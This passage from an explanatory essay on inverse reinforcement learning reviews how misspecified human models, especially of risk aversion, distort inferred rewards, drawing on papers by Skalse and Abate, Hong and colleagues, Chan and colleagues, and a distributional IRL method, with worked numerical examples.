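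The commuter's altered reward, with its charge for every car trip and cancelling credit for every jam, shows how a tiny change in traffic can lead the learner to a wrong prediction. If the charge is 100 minutes and the credit 500, the learner wrongly predicts the train as soon as the chance of a jam falls from 20 to 19 per cent. A smaller change in traffic would need a larger charge, and the theorem allows charges of any size.

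A learner could avoid this by rejecting rewards with enormous penalties and bonuses that cancel out. That rule would not exclude the −40 for the blocked route, because −40 is a moderate value, is assigned to an outcome, and is the only value that fits.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward can guarantee a small error when the observed policy is slightly off. This is because near-indifferent experts with opposite tastes behave almost identically. If one person gains 0.01 from driving and another loses 0.01, softmax choice at a temperature of 1 has them driving 50.25 and 49.75 per cent of the time. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which we might reasonably exclude. In a shorter paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate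 (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This is right about the worst case, but we can't infer from it how large the errors usually are.

### A more hopeful bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because this person departs from the model only in tiny intervals around the actions the learner observed.

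They then rule out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. With c for the degree of concavity, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

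where the divergence compares action probabilities in the states that the person visits. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a lower ceiling on the error. The blocked route follows the same pattern, since the error in f is 50 times the error in the assumed α.

Hong and colleagues apply their bound to people with slightly wrong beliefs about the dynamics and find that the error stays in proportion to the error in those beliefs. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the two papers make different assumptions about the reward. Skalse and Abate let every transition have its own reward. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify the reward, and in their experiments it has a single unknown parameter, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. Which result applies depends on how much the learner already knows about the form of the reward.

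None of the experiments concerned risk attitudes. Hong and colleagues simulated people who overestimate their control over a grid world, people who are short-sighted, and people who are still learning to land a spacecraft in a computer game. They also recorded ten real players of the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. In every case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the person matched their behaviour more closely.

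Their bound could in principle cover a risk-averse person who satisfies the concavity assumption, but it limits only the error in the reward, not the resulting loss. Hong and colleagues say that the loss can't be bounded without some knowledge of the new environment, because some dynamics magnify small disagreements. In the table for the blocked route, a learner that assumes 25 per cent chooses correctly when the alternative is a sure loss of 5, but when the alternative is a sure loss of 1, it would accept that loss to avoid the route and the expert would not.

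### Simulated people with known biases

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) is more directly relevant to risk. It simulated people with various biases and gave a learner a short list of possible rewards (64 in one set of problems). If the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. If it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it often still did much better than if it assumed noise alone, which is encouraging for anyone who has to guess how risk-averse an expert is.

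Two of the biases that Chan and colleagues simulate resemble risk attitudes. One, called prospect bias, replaces each reward r with log(1 + r) if it is a gain and with −c·log(1 + |r|) if it is a loss. They note that this is equivalent to changing the reward function, so the simulated person is risk-neutral about the sum of the transformed rewards. A learner that could infer those rewards would predict this person correctly under any dynamics. The case therefore can't show what happens when a learner encodes caution about the total in the reward function it infers.

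The other bias is pessimism, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by an exponential of its value and so makes bad outcomes seem more likely. A pessimist with a strength of −0.2 treats the route's 10 per cent chance of a blockage as 45 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that our CVaR expert plans for. At p = 0.9 the pessimist would also take the route rather than lose 5, because the route is worth at least 0 whatever the odds. A risk-neutral reward learned from the pessimist would fail in much the same way as before.

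Chan and colleagues also found that a bias in how a person treats risk can help a learner that models it correctly, though it is an obstacle if the learner models it wrongly. In one of their grids, a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, and so shows which one is larger. In their random environments, the learner's inferences were best when the person was strongly optimistic and the learner knew it.

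### Learning a distribution of rewards

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a method by Feiyang Wu, Ye Zhao and Anqi Wu, treats the reward for each action as random and infers its whole distribution, not just its average. It might therefore appear to avoid the problem. The algorithm compares the expert's returns with those of its own policy, quantile by quantile. It adjusts the reward distributions wherever its own policy's returns are higher, since an expert should not do worse than an imitator. It then improves the policy according to a risk measure, and repeats.

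One test of the algorithm used a grid with two good destinations, one with a reliable reward and one with a variable reward whose mean and standard deviation were both 1. A risk-averse agent chose the reliable one in nine episodes out of ten. The algorithm inferred that both destinations were good and that one was variable, while a Bayesian method that matches only the mean missed the variability. In simulations where robots risked a large penalty for going too fast or leaning too far, the algorithm needed only ten demonstrations to imitate risk-averse experts closely. A running robot trained this way scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for a robot that simply copied the expert's actions.

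But the user has to choose the risk measure in advance. The default is the mean of the worst 5 per cent of returns, and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves learning the measure from demonstrations to future work. The paper reports that the results don't depend much on the choice of measure, as long as it is not too far from the expert's own attitude to risk. The paper also doesn't claim to recover a unique reward.

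The ambiguity remains, but it is now between the expert's risk aversion and the distribution of rewards. For a normally distributed reward with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the worst 20 per cent is μ − 1.40σ, and the mean of the worst 5 per cent is μ − 2.06σ. Suppose the expert values a destination by the mean of its worst 20 per cent of rewards, and the variable destination has a true mean and standard deviation of 1. The expert then values it at −0.40. A learner that knows the mean but assumes the expert uses the worst 5 per cent will infer a standard deviation of 0.68. If the learner doesn't know the mean, a certain reward of −0.40 explains the behaviour equally well, and only its prior beliefs about rewards can decide between the two explanations.

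The main tests used the dynamics of the demonstrations, where such an error may not show. Suppose the route to the variable destination later becomes hazardous, adding an independent normal risk with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner is given this distribution. The expert now values the trip at −0.98. The learner combines the new risk with its underestimate of the old one, applies its exaggerated risk aversion to both, and values the trip at −1.49. If the alternative were a sure loss of 1.2, the expert would make the trip and the learner would take the loss.
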